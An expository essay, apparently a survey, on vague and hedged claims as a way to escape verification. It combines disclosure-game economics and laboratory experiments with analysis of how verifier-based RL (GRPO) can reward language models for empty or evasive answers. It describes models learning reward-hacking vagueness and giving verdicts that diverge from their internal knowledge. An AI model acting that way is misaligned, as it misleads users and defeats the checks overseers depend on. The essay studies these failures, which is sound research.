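# Vague and hedged claims as a way to avoid being checked

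## Claims that can be checked and claims that cannot be wrong

A vague or hedged claim commits a speaker to less than they could have said. People often make such claims because they don't know the exact answer. But a speaker who is penalized for every error that others can detect may also avoid the penalty by giving a range instead of a number, adding "possibly" to the answer, or offering a verdict that nobody can test. Economists have studied this behaviour since the early 1980s, typically with sellers, prosecutors and company managers as the speakers. It now has practical importance in machine learning, because developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, by having an automatic checker grade what the models write, and a model can also get better grades by committing to less.

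### Claims as sets of possible situations

We can measure how vague a claim is by counting the situations it rules out, meaning those that are possible as far as the listener knows but in which the claim would be false. The more situations a claim rules out, the more specific it is, and a claim that rules out none is empty.

A listener wants to know what year a painter was born, and knows only that it was between 1701 and 1900, which leaves 200 possible years. If the painter was born in 1871, the answers "1871", "the 1870s" and "the nineteenth century" are all true, but they leave open 1, 10 and 100 years. Whether an answer is vague also depends on what the speaker knows. "The 1870s" is vague from someone who has read the birth register, but it may be the most precise answer that someone with only an old photograph from school can give.

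Carnap and Bar-Hillel's *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952) treats the information in a sentence as its content, which is the set of situations the sentence excludes (*Semantic Conceptions of Information*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005). If all situations are equally likely and a claim leaves open a share p of them, one of the paper's measures of the claim's information is log₂(1/p), the number of times the claim halves the list of possibilities. If an event could have happened in any of 200 years, "the nineteenth century" halves the list once, "the 1870s" about 4.3 times and "1871" about 7.6 times.

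The measure takes no account of truth. In the encyclopedia's example, a caterer expects guests at an event that exactly 200 people will attend. By this measure, the false statement "201 people" is more informative than the true statement "between 100 and 200 people". A self-contradiction has the highest content because it excludes every situation. Rewarding specificity alone would therefore mean rewarding made-up details.

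Economists use the same sets. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025), a message is a set of possible states that must contain the true one and may contain others. Under this rule, a speaker cannot say "the 1860s" of our painter but can say "the nineteenth century". Sceptical listeners can sometimes force such a speaker to reveal everything, a result known as unraveling.

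### Ways of not committing

The table lists the answers a speaker might give about the painter and what a checker who has the birth register can do with each answer.

| Answer | Years left open, of 200 | What the checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| "1871" | 1 | Confirm or refute it |
| "The 1870s" | 10 | Confirm or refute it |
| "The nineteenth century" | 100 | Confirm or refute it |
| "Possibly 1871" | 1, with weaker backing | Grade the year and ignore "possibly", or accept almost anything |
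| "I don't know" | 200 | Record that no answer came |
| "In some year or other" | 200 | Confirm it, whatever the year |

A wide claim such as "the 1870s" can still be wrong, for example if a register entry shows the date was 1869. But checking whether the claim is true does not show how much more precise the speaker could have been. The credit given to a true but wide answer therefore matters, and researchers who write instructions for automatic graders disagree about it. The instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) count an answer as correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the reference answer, so "the nineteenth century" would seem to receive as much credit as "1871". *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) likewise accepts an answer that is "correct but vague". *Cortex* (2026) instead classes an answer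 "too vague to make a factual claim" as "not attempted", together with refusals.

The grading instructions for *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a test of 1,000 short factual questions from Google, use the example of a paper with 120,000 citations. Any figure from 118,000 to 122,000 is correct, "100k" is incorrect, and "around 100k" and "more than 50k" count as not attempted. Adding "around" therefore turns an error into a non-answer, which raises the score because the score depends partly on accuracy among attempted questions.

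A hedge weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim without making the claim less precise. "Possibly 1871" still names a single year. In *Hedged testimony*, the philosopher Peter van Elswyk defines hedging as a change in how strongly a speaker presents a content. Benton and van Elswyk (2020) argue in *Hedged Assertion* that hedges weaken commitment by conveying that the speaker does not know. They also point out that the same word can be part of the content. If someone asks who left the party, "Jane probably left" is a hedged claim about Jane, but if someone asks who *probably* left, the same reply is a full-strength claim about probabilities.

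A checker has to choose one of these readings. The grader of Haas and colleagues ignores the hedge, so a hedged answer is correct if it settles on the right names and incorrect if it settles on a wrong one. A checker who instead reads "possibly 1871" as a statement about what is possible can almost never mark it wrong, since an entry for 1874 does not show that the speaker's evidence ruled out 1871. Speakers can also hedge by offering alternatives, as in "either 1871 or 1874". Haas and colleagues count such lists as not attempted unless the speaker finally chooses one, so listing guesses gains nothing.

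Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, prefer that language models express doubt by making less specific claims, because nobody can say what level of confidence "likely" or "I guess" stands for. It is at least clear what a less specific claim commits the model to. They place abstention at the far end of the same scale, as a claim compatible with every possible world. "I don't know" rules out no answer, so the right answer cannot refute it. It could still be false, since the speaker may in fact know, but a checker who has only the right answer cannot tell.

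An empty claim rules out as little as an abstention does, but it has the form of an answer. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. A specification is a formal statement of what a program does, and a proof checker establishes whether the program satisfies it. Every program satisfies the specification "ensures true", so the proof checker always passes it. After an abstention, the listener at least knows that no answer was given, whereas the empty specification is recorded as a success.

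Finally, a claim can be specific and false and still be safe. If the parish had burned its registers, anyone could say "1874" of the painter without being caught. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study such a case, in which a model must judge whether a piece of code is correct. The answer BUGGY comes with an input on which the code should fail, and running the code shows whether it does. The answer CORRECT rules out every bug, but tests can only show that code is wrong, so a test-based reward goes to CORRECT on every buggy program whose bug the tests miss. This safety depends on the checker, and a better test would end it, whereas emptiness is a property of the claim itself.

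### Verifiers, rewards and training

A verifier checks an output and grades it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training language models, describes two kinds of grades. Rule-based grades come from a fixed program, which might compare a maths answer with the solution or run a set of tests. Model-based grades come from a second model, trained on human preferences or labels, and are used for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness. The book recommends rules where they are available, partly because they are hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal". If the proxy is truth and the goal is to tell the reader something true, a vague claim can satisfy the proxy without meeting the goal, because it can be true and still tell the reader nothing.

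The grade becomes a reward, which training tries to maximize. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and the model is adjusted to make the well-rewarded outputs more likely. One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same prompt several times. Huang and colleagues describe each answer's "advantage" as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of the group's rewards. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less so, which means that even a poor answer can be reinforced if its reward is above the group's average.

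### When the safe statement pays more

Suppose a safe statement always earns a reward of b, while a specific statement earns r if it is right, which happens with probability p, and nothing if it is wrong. The specific statement then earns pr on average, so the safe one earns more on average whenever b > pr.

A realistic value for p is 0.7, roughly the accuracy that Bottman and Oblomkov measured for a small model on grade-school maths problems before RL. With r = 1, the specific answer scores 0.7 on average, which is better than a safe statement that scores 0.6 but worse than one that scores 0.8. If r rises to 2, the average becomes 1.4, which is better than both. Specific answers do worst when the grader gives wide answers full credit. Then b = r = 1, and the specific answer has a lower average score unless it is certain to be right. A model that gets 99 birth years in 100 right would still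 score higher by answering "the nineteenth century", provided it is sure of the century.

GRPO turns this comparison into pressure on the model. Picture a group of eight answers, four of them safe at b = 0.8 and four specific with p = 0.7 and r = 1. The expected average reward is 0.75. The safe answers stand 0.05 above it and the specific ones, taken together, 0.05 below it, even though each specific answer that turns out right beats every safe one. In general, for a group of n answers of which k are safe, Bottman and Oblomkov derive these expected advantages:

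- safe answer: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)
- specific answer: k/n × (pr − b)

The formulas omit the division by the spread, which shifts the threshold somewhat, but training moves the model in the same direction in every group that contains both kinds of answer. Once a group contains only safe answers, all the advantages are zero, so training on that group doesn't move the model away from them.

A maze experiment in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly this can happen. The researchers trained a small neural network to steer an agent to a goal worth 1. An easily reached safe square was worth 0.4, and hitting a wall or running out of time was worth nothing. Within a few training steps under GRPO, the agent was heading for the safe square every time and had stopped solving the maze. With a closely related method, the same collapse occurred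 at every safe reward they tried from 0.3 upward, while at 0.1 the agent's rate of choosing the safe square fell towards zero. The ranking of outcomes was the one they intended, because they wanted the agent to use the safe square when the goal was out of reach. They got a useful policy when they kept the safe reward b below the network's current success rate p (the condition b < pr, with the goal reward r = 1).

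### Honest and evasive hedging

Two speakers may say "the 1870s" about the painter for different reasons. One has only the school photograph and is reporting all that it supports. The other has read the register but gives only the decade, because naming the year would get the same reward and add a small risk of error if they misread the entry. A reward computed from the speaker's words and the correct year will be the same in both cases.

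The two differ in whether the claim is as specific as the evidence supports. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an editing system that tries to make language models' claims this specific. For each claim in a draft, the system considers the original wording, a less specific version and omission, and keeps the most specific version that has enough support. If the evidence shows that the parties signed an agreement in Geneva but does not support the year in the draft, the system keeps Geneva and drops the year.

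Van Elswyk similarly distinguishes the function of hedging from a particular speaker's reasons for doing it. He argues that hedging persists in language because it alerts hearers to risk, which benefits both speakers and hearers. If it only protected speakers' reputations, hearers would have reason to suspect deception behind each "I think" and would stop giving hedged statements any weight. Individual speakers can still hedge for strategic reasons, which deprives their hearers of grounds for a firmer belief.

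The hedges that language models produce unprompted are a poor guide to their errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. The wording scored 0.56 for telling right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures cannot show how many of the hedges were evasive, since a hedge on a right answer may still express real doubt.

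To find that out, a researcher needs evidence about the model beyond its answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, estimate a model's belief from the probability it gives to each option in a multiple-choice question and compare it with what the model tells a user. Their index is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between the two. It is near 0 when claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 when the two are nearly unrelated. Bottman and Oblomkov looked at internal activity in models that RL had trained to give the same verdict on true and false cases. A simple classifier fitted before that training could still tell the cases apart. Ordinary rewards use neither the option probabilities nor the internal activity.

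None of this requires an intention to deceive. *The Polite Liar* (2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech indifferent to truth, and attributes this indifference in language models to "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning that training on human approval pushes a model towards answers that please people, whether or not they are true. That is too strong as a general description, since people do give lower ratings to errors they notice. It fits even less well when a verifier checks the answers, because false claims then lose reward. But training with a verifier may still not reward specificity. If training makes above-average answers more common, it will make wide claims more common wherever they score above average, without any plan to conceal anything. Honest hedging needs no motive either, since a model could learn to hedge exactly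 where it tends to be wrong simply because training rewarded it for doing so.

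## Why a sceptical reader should defeat vagueness, and when this fails

A reader can question why a claim is vague. If a seller who knows exactly how many apples are in a box says only that there are at least six, the buyer can ask why the seller did not say seven. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a proof that a seller gains nothing from vagueness when the buyer reasons this way. This result depends on several conditions, and vagueness can benefit the seller when one of them fails.

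### How unraveling works

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studies a seller who knows a product's quality and a buyer who does not. The seller can tell less than the whole truth but cannot get away with lying, because the buyer can check every statement after the sale at no cost. Saying nothing counts as naming every possible quality. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise lets a salesman be vague but not false. Titova and Zhang take their rule that a message must contain the truth from a 1986 paper by Milgrom and John Roberts.

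Suppose quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, with every number equally likely. The sender knows the number and can be vague about it but can't lie, so a sender of quality 6 may say "6", "6 to 10" or "1 to 10", but not "7 to 10". The reader sees the message, estimates the average quality of the senders who would send it, and pays that amount.

If every sender at first says "1 to 10", the reader guesses 5.5, so senders of quality 6 or more would do better by naming their exact number. Once they do, only senders of quality 1 to 5 still say "1 to 10", and the reader lowers the guess to 3. The next group, senders of quality 4 and 5, would then also do better by naming their exact number.

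| Qualities still saying "1 to 10" | Reader's guess | Who gains by naming the exact number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Unraveling can also be proved in one step, without the rounds. Suppose senders of different qualities share a message, and let h be the highest of those qualities. The reader's guess is an average of h and lower numbers, so it is below h. But the sender of quality h could say "h" instead. Nobody else can truthfully say that, so the reader would have to guess h, and the sender would switch. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing what they do, senders of different qualities therefore never share a message, and the reader can work out each sender's quality.

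Milgrom reaches this conclusion with an argument about averages. Every sender can prove their quality, so in equilibrium the reader never guesses too low. A rational reader's guesses are also right on average, so none can be too high either, and every guess must be exactly right. A sender could gain from vagueness only if the reader underrated a better sender, who can always prevent this by proving their quality.

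A reader who is told "6 to 10" should guess exactly 6. The message rules out anything below 6, and if the reader guessed anything higher, a sender of quality 6 would use the message to pass for something better. The reader therefore assumes the worst quality that the message allows, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

Unraveling means that a sceptical reader can work out a sender's quality even when the message is vague. If every sender says "at least" followed by their true quality, almost all the messages are vague, but "at least 6" comes only from quality 6, so the reader loses no information. Counting vague statements therefore does not show whether speakers have hidden anything from sceptical readers. Grossman adds that buyers need no past experience with the seller to draw the inference, because they only have to realise that a better seller would have said more.

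### What keeps information hidden

A naive reader takes "6 to 10" at face value and guesses the middle, 8. If half of the readers are naive and the other half are sceptical and guess 6, the average guess is 7, and the sender of quality 6 gains a point by being vague. If a share n of readers is naive, the average guess is 6 + 2n, so the sender gains as long as any readers are naive.

When some readers are naive, the worst senders gain most from vagueness. Suppose a sender of quality q says "q to 10". Sceptics still infer q, so they are no worse off, but naive readers guess halfway between q and 10 and overestimate the quality. If half the readers are naive, the sender gains (10 − q)/4 points on average, which is 1 point for quality 6 and 2.25 points for quality 1. Laboratory experiments can test how many real readers are naive.

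Senders may be able to stay vague even with a sceptical reader if the reader can respond in only a few ways. Grossman and Milgrom assume that any improvement in the reader's belief brings a better response, such as a higher price or a larger order. Titova and Zhang point out that this fails for a buyer who can only buy or not buy. Suppose the buyer buys whenever expected quality is at least 6. If every sender from quality 2 to quality 10 says "2 to 10", expected quality is 6 and the buyer buys. The sender of quality 10 could prove its quality but would gain nothing by doing so. Quality 1 cannot join, because the message would be false. Under full disclosure only qualities 6 to 10 would sell, so the vague message allows qualities 2 to 5 to sell as well.

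Titova and Zhang prove that such an arrangement, if it involves no randomness, is an equilibrium when no sender can do better by proving the exact state and the reader's action after each message is the best response to the group of senders who send it. Full disclosure also meets these conditions, so the theory does not determine which arrangement will occur.

When the receiver has three possible responses, good senders may share a message with bad ones while middling senders use a different message. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer buys a product if its expected quality is at least 1/2, and also buys an add-on if it is at least 3/4. The seller earns 0.5 from the product alone and 1 from the bundle. In the seller's best equilibrium, qualities from 5/16 to 11/16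 share a message that sells the product. Qualities above 11/16 share a message with those from 1/4 to 5/16, and it sells the bundle. The average quality in each group exactly meets the buyer's threshold for that purchase. The seller earns about 0.56 on average, compared with 0.375 under full disclosure.

Being able to prove quality still limits what the seller can hide. If the product alone earns 0.6, the seller would like to extend the middle group beyond 3/4. But a seller whose quality is above 3/4 can prove it and sell the bundle, so the group has to end at 3/4.

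The case closest to honest hedging is one where the reader is unsure what the sender knows or can prove. Milgrom says that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Many later models drop this assumption. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes their common theme, which is that unraveling fails when the reader is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove a lack of evidence.

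In an example with twenty senders, two have each quality from 1 to 10. One of each pair knows their exact quality, and the other knows only whether it is in the lower or upper half. The five less informed senders in the upper half can say nothing more precise than "6 to 10", and their average quality is 8. The informed senders of quality 6 and 7 can say the same thing. If they do, the group's average falls to 53/7, or about 7.6, which is still more than either would get by naming the exact number. The informed sender of quality 8 does better by proving it.

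Even a perfectly rational reader cannot undo this, so the reader's guess for the five honest senders is 0.4 lower than they deserve. An informed sender can hide only behind a claim that a less informed sender could also make. If the informed sender of quality 7 said "7 to 10", the reader would realize that this sender knew more than which half the quality was in, and would assume the worst.

Senders may also stay silent because proving their quality would hurt them. A firm might have to pay an auditor, or its disclosure might help a competitor. If proof lowers a sender's payoff by 2 points in the 1-to-10 example, senders of quality 1 to 4 can all stay silent, and the reader will guess 2.5. A sender of quality 4 would be left with only 2 after proving it, while a sender of quality 5 would be left with 3 and so speaks up.

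Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat doubt about the sender's evidence as a special case of random disclosure costs, where the cost is either zero or infinite and only the sender knows which. They also reject the common claim that disclosure costs imply withholding. In our example, a cost of 0.4 would leave a sender with quality 2 with 1.6, more than the 1.5 from sharing a message with quality 1, so every quality is still revealed. In their model, full disclosure can survive a larger fixed cost if very bad outcomes are common enough, because readers then take silence as a sign of a very bad outcome.

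Some claims cannot be proved. Grossman mentions a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which no third party can easily check. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that the unraveling argument fails when only some senders can prove exactly what they are. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) adds that such games typically have many equilibria, depending on how readers would interpret messages that nobody sends.

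Grossman's remedy is to guarantee an outcome instead of a claim. A lawyer who cannot prove their skill can charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. If buyers dislike risk and cannot affect the outcome, they can treat anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality, much as they would an incomplete disclosure.

Limited attention matters too. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only k of the seller's facts. The seller reports the k most favourable ones, and the buyer concludes only that the unreported facts are no better than the worst reported one.

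Finally, the sender has to want the reader to know. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) study senders who never gain by revealing everything. For example, a customer who tells a monopolist exactly what a product is worth to them will be charged that full amount and gain nothing from buying it. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang find that such settings have equilibria ranging from full disclosure to none.

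The theory predicts that vague messages hide nothing in any equilibrium if several conditions hold. The sender must be able to prove any true claim at no cost, and the reader must know this. The sender must also always gain from a more favourable belief, and the reader must respond to every improvement and ask why a sender was vague. Vagueness can hide information only if at least one of these conditions fails. One failure may not be enough, since senders can still disclose everything when proof has a small cost, and a reader with few options may still learn everything. Even when a speaker fears being caught in an error, we should therefore expect evasion to succeed only if something also stops the reader from assuming the worst.

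### Evidence games

In all these games the reader responds after seeing the message, whereas someone who trains a model fixes the rewards first. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) examines whether the order matters.

In their main example, a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. With probability 1/2, the professor has no evidence and is worth 60 on average. With probability 1/4, the professor has good evidence and is worth 90, and with probability 1/4, the professor has bad evidence and is worth 30. The professor can withhold evidence but cannot invent it. A professor with good evidence shows it and gets 90. One with bad evidence stays quiet, so the dean pays any silent professor the average worth of the two silent groups, which is (0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30)/0.75 = 50.

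The dean can't do better by announcing a salary policy in advance. To get professors to reveal bad evidence, the dean would have to pay at least as much for it as for silence. But a professor with bad evidence is worth less than one with no evidence, so the dean wants to pay him less. The best the dean can do is pay them the same, and the best common salary is 50, as before.

In the general model, each sender holds some evidence and can always present all of it or only part. If Ann can pass for Bob and Bob can pass for Carol, then Ann can pass for Carol. The twenty senders above fit this description, since anyone who knows that the quality is 6 can pass for someone who knows only that it is 6 to 10. Every sender wants the highest possible reward. The reader can choose any reward on a continuous scale and wants it to be as close as possible to the right one, so any mixture of senders has a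 single best reward, and the reader does steadily worse the further the reward is above or below it.

These games often have implausible equilibria. Suppose we change the example so that a professor with only an accepted paper is worth 102, and add a professor with both an accepted paper and a rejected one, who is worth 42. The dean could ignore all evidence and pay everyone 60, believing that anyone who shows an acceptance is probably hiding a rejection. Nobody would then show an acceptance, so the dean would never learn that this belief was wrong.

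Hart and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring equilibria to be truth-leaning. This means that a sender tells the whole truth whenever no other message would leave the sender better off, and that a reader who receives a message nobody sends in equilibrium takes it at face value. The dean would therefore have to pay 102 for a lone acceptance, so professors would start showing lone acceptances.

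Hart and colleagues prove that all truth-leaning equilibria of such a game give the same rewards, and that these are also the best rewards the reader could commit to in advance. The result depends on every sender wanting a higher reward. Suppose a professor with bad evidence preferred a salary near 50, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. The dean could then promise 75 for silence and 30 for bad evidence, and this professor would show the evidence. The promise would have to be binding, because a silent professor would now be worth only 60.

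### Fixing a reward before training

If this theorem applied to training, a designer could find the best fixed reward for each message by working out what quality a rational reader would expect from it. Among the twenty senders, that would be about 7.6 for "6 to 10" and the exact quality for an exact claim. The table compares 7.6 with two other rewards for "6 to 10". For each, it adds up the squared differences between what each sender in the upper half gets and what they should get, which is taken to be 8 for the five who know only the range.

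| Reward for "6 to 10" | Informed senders who gain by using it | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 8, as a naive reader would pay | 6 and 7 | 5 |
| 7.6, the average of those who use it | 6 and 7 | 3.7 |
| 6, the worst case | None | 20 |

The worst-case reward was the right response when every sender knew the exact quality. Here it stops the evasion but gives five honest senders 2 points too few each. By the theorem, no other scheme beats 7.6, not even one with a bonus for admitting to a 6, because the bonus would have to raise the reward for a proven 6 to at least the reward for "6 to 10". The best reward still marks vagueness down somewhat because of who might be using it. Hart and colleagues use the same logic to argue that judges and juries should be free to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence.

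It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The assumption that every sender wants more fits well, since training pushes a model towards higher reward whatever information it has. But a language model can make false claims, which these games don't allow. A model may also lack the information to determine whether its specific answer is right. A wrong answer loses reward, so the risk of error works like a disclosure cost that is highest where the model is least reliable.

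Ordinary training does not supply the truth-leaning tie-break either. If "the nineteenth century" and "1871" earn the same reward, GRPO favours neither, so the designer would have to add a small extra reward for the fuller answer. The whole truth may also be unavailable, for instance if the grader cannot credit an answer more precise than its reference. Hart and colleagues show that when a sender cannot present the whole truth, some equilibria are worse for the reader than the best reward policy set in advance.

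Many verifiers can only pass or fail an answer, so the theorem does not apply to them. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, gives an example in which a regulator must approve or reject an aircraft design. The design is equally likely to be good or bad, and the manufacturer of a bad design has evidence against it two times in three. The regulator approves only if the chance of a good design is at least 2/3.

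If manufacturers always disclosed bad evidence, a silent manufacturer would have a 3/4 chance of having a good design. The regulator would approve it, so a manufacturer with bad evidence would gain by hiding it. If manufacturers always hid bad evidence, the chance would be only 1/2 and the regulator would reject. Hiding would then gain nothing, so a truth-leaning manufacturer would have to disclose. Hiding the evidence some of the time does not resolve the conflict either, so the game has no truth-leaning equilibrium.

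The largest difference may be that a fixed reward does not adjust to how senders use a message. A rational reader lowers the guess for "6 to 10" once evasive senders begin to use it. If a designer set the reward for that phrase at 8 after seeing only honest uses, it would stay at 8 even after senders with a 6 or 7 began using the phrase to be evasive. Such a reward acts like a naive reader unless the designer predicts who will use each message or revises the reward as training proceeds. To do either, the designer needs to know how often a vague answer comes from a model that could have said more.

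## Laboratory experiments with people who may answer vaguely

Economists can use laboratory experiments to measure how many readers take vague messages at face value. They decide what each sender knows, so they can tell which vague senders could have said more. They also pay readers for accurate guesses, which gives readers a reason to consider why a message is vague.

### A game with true but vague messages

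In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) divided 158 people in Munich into senders and readers. Everyone played 15 rounds, each with a randomly chosen, anonymous partner. In each round, the sender saw a number from 0 to 5, each equally likely, and could send the reader a message about it. The reader then guessed the number in steps of one half, and both players learned the true number and the guess.

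Two groups had different rules for messages. In the flexible group of 80 people, senders could name any unbroken range that contained their number. In the precise group of 78, senders who sent a message had to name the exact number. Senders in both groups could also stay silent, and nobody could lie.

Readers earned more points the closer they guessed, and senders earned more the higher the reader guessed. At the end the researchers picked one round at random, and each point from that round added one percentage point to the player's chance of winning €8 instead of €1. A point in that round was therefore worth 7 cents on average.

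Suppose a sender whose number is 2 says "2 to 5". A sceptical reader guesses 2, which earns the reader 100 points and the sender 46. A naive reader guesses the middle of the range, 3.5, and both players earn 79. The naive guess costs the reader 21 points (€1.47) and brings the sender an extra 33 (€2.31). Silence can cost the reader more. A naive reader who gets no message guesses 2.5. If the number is 0, that guess costs the reader 42 points and brings the sender an extra 58.

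### Two kinds of reader

When some readers are naive, a sender does best by naming the range from their own number up to 5. Senders with a 3, 4 or 5 most often did this from the first rounds. Senders with a 2 mostly stayed silent at first, but from the sixth round their most common message was "2 to 5". Only senders with a 1 kept preferring silence, though by the last five rounds they sent "1 to 5" almost as often.

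The readers' guesses clustered at the bottom of the range and exactly in the middle. If the bottom is 0 and the top is 1, the average guess was 0.25, while the true number averaged 0.13. For a message such as "2 to 5", that means guessing about a third of a unit too high. The true average was above 0 because some senders stayed silent or named a range that began below their own number. A reader who always guessed the bottom of the range would therefore have been slightly too low on average.

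Deversi and colleagues classed readers as naive if they guessed the exact middle in at least 15% of the rounds where they did not learn the exact number. By this standard, 43% of readers were naive. The threshold is low, so this group includes people who made the mistake only some of the time.

Readers became more sceptical with practice. In the flexible group, the average guess fell from 32% of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five. In the precise group, where silence was the only way to hide a number, it fell from 38% to 27%. Readers still overestimated the numbers in every part of the experiment, even though they knew what senders wanted and, unlike most readers outside a laboratory, saw the true number right after each guess.

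Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied a similar game and also found that many readers are not sceptical enough about silence unless they get repeated feedback. Readers' guesses closely followed the beliefs they reported, which suggests that they misjudged which senders stay silent and were not just guessing carelessly. Senders' beliefs about readers were accurate on average, and senders who expected a more generous response to silence stayed silent more often.

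Readers were more sophisticated in other experiments. Deversi and colleagues cite three studies from 1989 to 2003 in which senders revealed nearly all their information after enough repetitions, although several readers competed in auctions, which may have caused the result. They also cite an experiment by Li and Schipper (2020) in which senders could be vague and players reasoned through many steps. Those players took both roles, while players in Munich kept one role throughout. Someone who has just used a wide range to hide a low number may find it easier to notice when another sender does the same.

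The numbers in these games also have no personal significance for the reader. People reading about their own abilities or health may find the worst interpretation unpleasant and be slower to accept it.

### Requiring exact answers

Senders in the precise group could not use ranges. Every reader understood their messages, since each gave an exact number, but they disclosed something in only 51.5% of rounds, compared with 75% in the flexible group. Almost none of those senders disclosed a 0 or a 1, while 40% of those with a 2 and more than 80% of those with a higher number disclosed it.

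Readers also guessed too high when a sender in the precise group said nothing. Their average guess was about 1.65, while the true average was 1.25. Requiring exact answers therefore replaced one way of hiding low numbers with another, and it is not obvious that readers should benefit.

In theory they do. The table shows how far off the theory predicts readers will be if half of them are naive. In that case, senders with a 0 or a 1 stay silent under the exact rule, and sceptical readers guess 0.5 when a sender is silent.

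| Sender's number | Naive reader, ranges allowed | Naive reader, exact or silent | Sceptical reader, ranges allowed | Sceptical reader, exact or silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.25 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.17 |

Sceptical readers do slightly worse under the exact rule because they can work out the true number from "1 to 5" but can't tell whether silence means a 0 or a 1. Naive readers gain much more than sceptical readers lose. Deversi and colleagues prove that the average reader gains from the rule, whatever the share of naive readers. If most readers are sceptical, senders do so badly by staying silent that almost all of them disclose, so sceptical readers have few chances to guess wrong. The result also held in 2,226 of 2,250 simulations in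 which some qualities were more common than others. In the 24 exceptions, nearly all senders had very high quality.

The evidence is clearest for naive readers, whose guesses were about 0.25 closer to the truth in the precise group, a statistically significant difference. Sceptical readers' guesses were 0.14 further from the truth in that group, and guesses for all readers together were only 0.06 closer, but both of these differences could be due to chance.

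Deversi and colleagues attribute the weak overall result to mistakes by a few senders. In 12 rounds, 11 of them in the precise group, a sender with a 5 stayed silent, which gained the sender nothing and left the reader's guess far off. In the 70% of rounds where senders followed the predicted strategy, guesses in the precise group were 0.16 closer, a significant difference.

They chose this restriction after seeing the data, and it could have left the two groups with different mixes of numbers, so they also compared the groups separately for each number. Readers in the precise group were closer to the truth by 0.53 when the number was 2, by 0.37 when it was 3, and by 0.12 when it was 4. The result for a 1 was similar in size but less certain, and there was no clear difference for a 0 or a 5. This supports the theory, though the benefit to readers as a whole still depends on senders who know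 what is good for them, as professional marketers probably do.

The researchers identified naive readers from the same guesses whose accuracy they then measured, but they obtained a similar result when they grouped readers by school mathematics grades, which the experiment could not have affected. Readers with weaker grades were 0.34 closer to the truth in the precise group than in the other group, and those with better grades did about equally well in both.

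Rules of this kind already exist. Stiftung Warentest, a German organisation that tests consumer products, gives each product an exact mark and a verbal grade such as "very good". Companies may not advertise the grade without the mark. Such a rule is easier to enforce than compulsory disclosure, because a regulator can see a vague claim but may not know whether a silent company had anything to report.

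An exact claim may still be hard to read. Deversi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which senders had to disclose their number but could present it as the sum of many numbers. Senders with low numbers used complicated sums, and some readers were fooled because they overestimated their ability to work out the sums.

The Munich senders always knew their exact number, so the experiment could not measure the harm an exact-answer rule does to people who are vague because they are unsure. Deversi and colleagues acknowledge that requiring precision from such people would make readers too confident. They add that a rule against vagueness might discourage senders from acquiring information, because it limits how they can use that information.

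### Senders who want to pass for someone else

Every sender in Munich wanted the reader to guess as high as possible. Hagenbach and Perez (2018), in *Communication with evidence in the lab*, varied what senders wanted, again with messages that had to be true but could be partial. They represent each game as a graph, with an arrow from one type of sender to another if the first would gain by passing for the second. Senders disclosed everything if their interests matched the reader's and used vague messages if they didn't.

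In the Munich game, players only want to pass for higher numbers, so a reader can safely assume the lowest number in a range. If instead type A wants to pass for B, B for C, and C for A, a reader who is told "A, B or C" has no safe guess. Guessing B rewards A for being vague, guessing C rewards B, and guessing A rewards C.

Hagenbach and Perez found that senders did better, and readers worse, in games with such loops. Assuming the worst about a vague answer protects readers only if they can tell which answer the sender would least like to give.

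### Vague messages in place of lies

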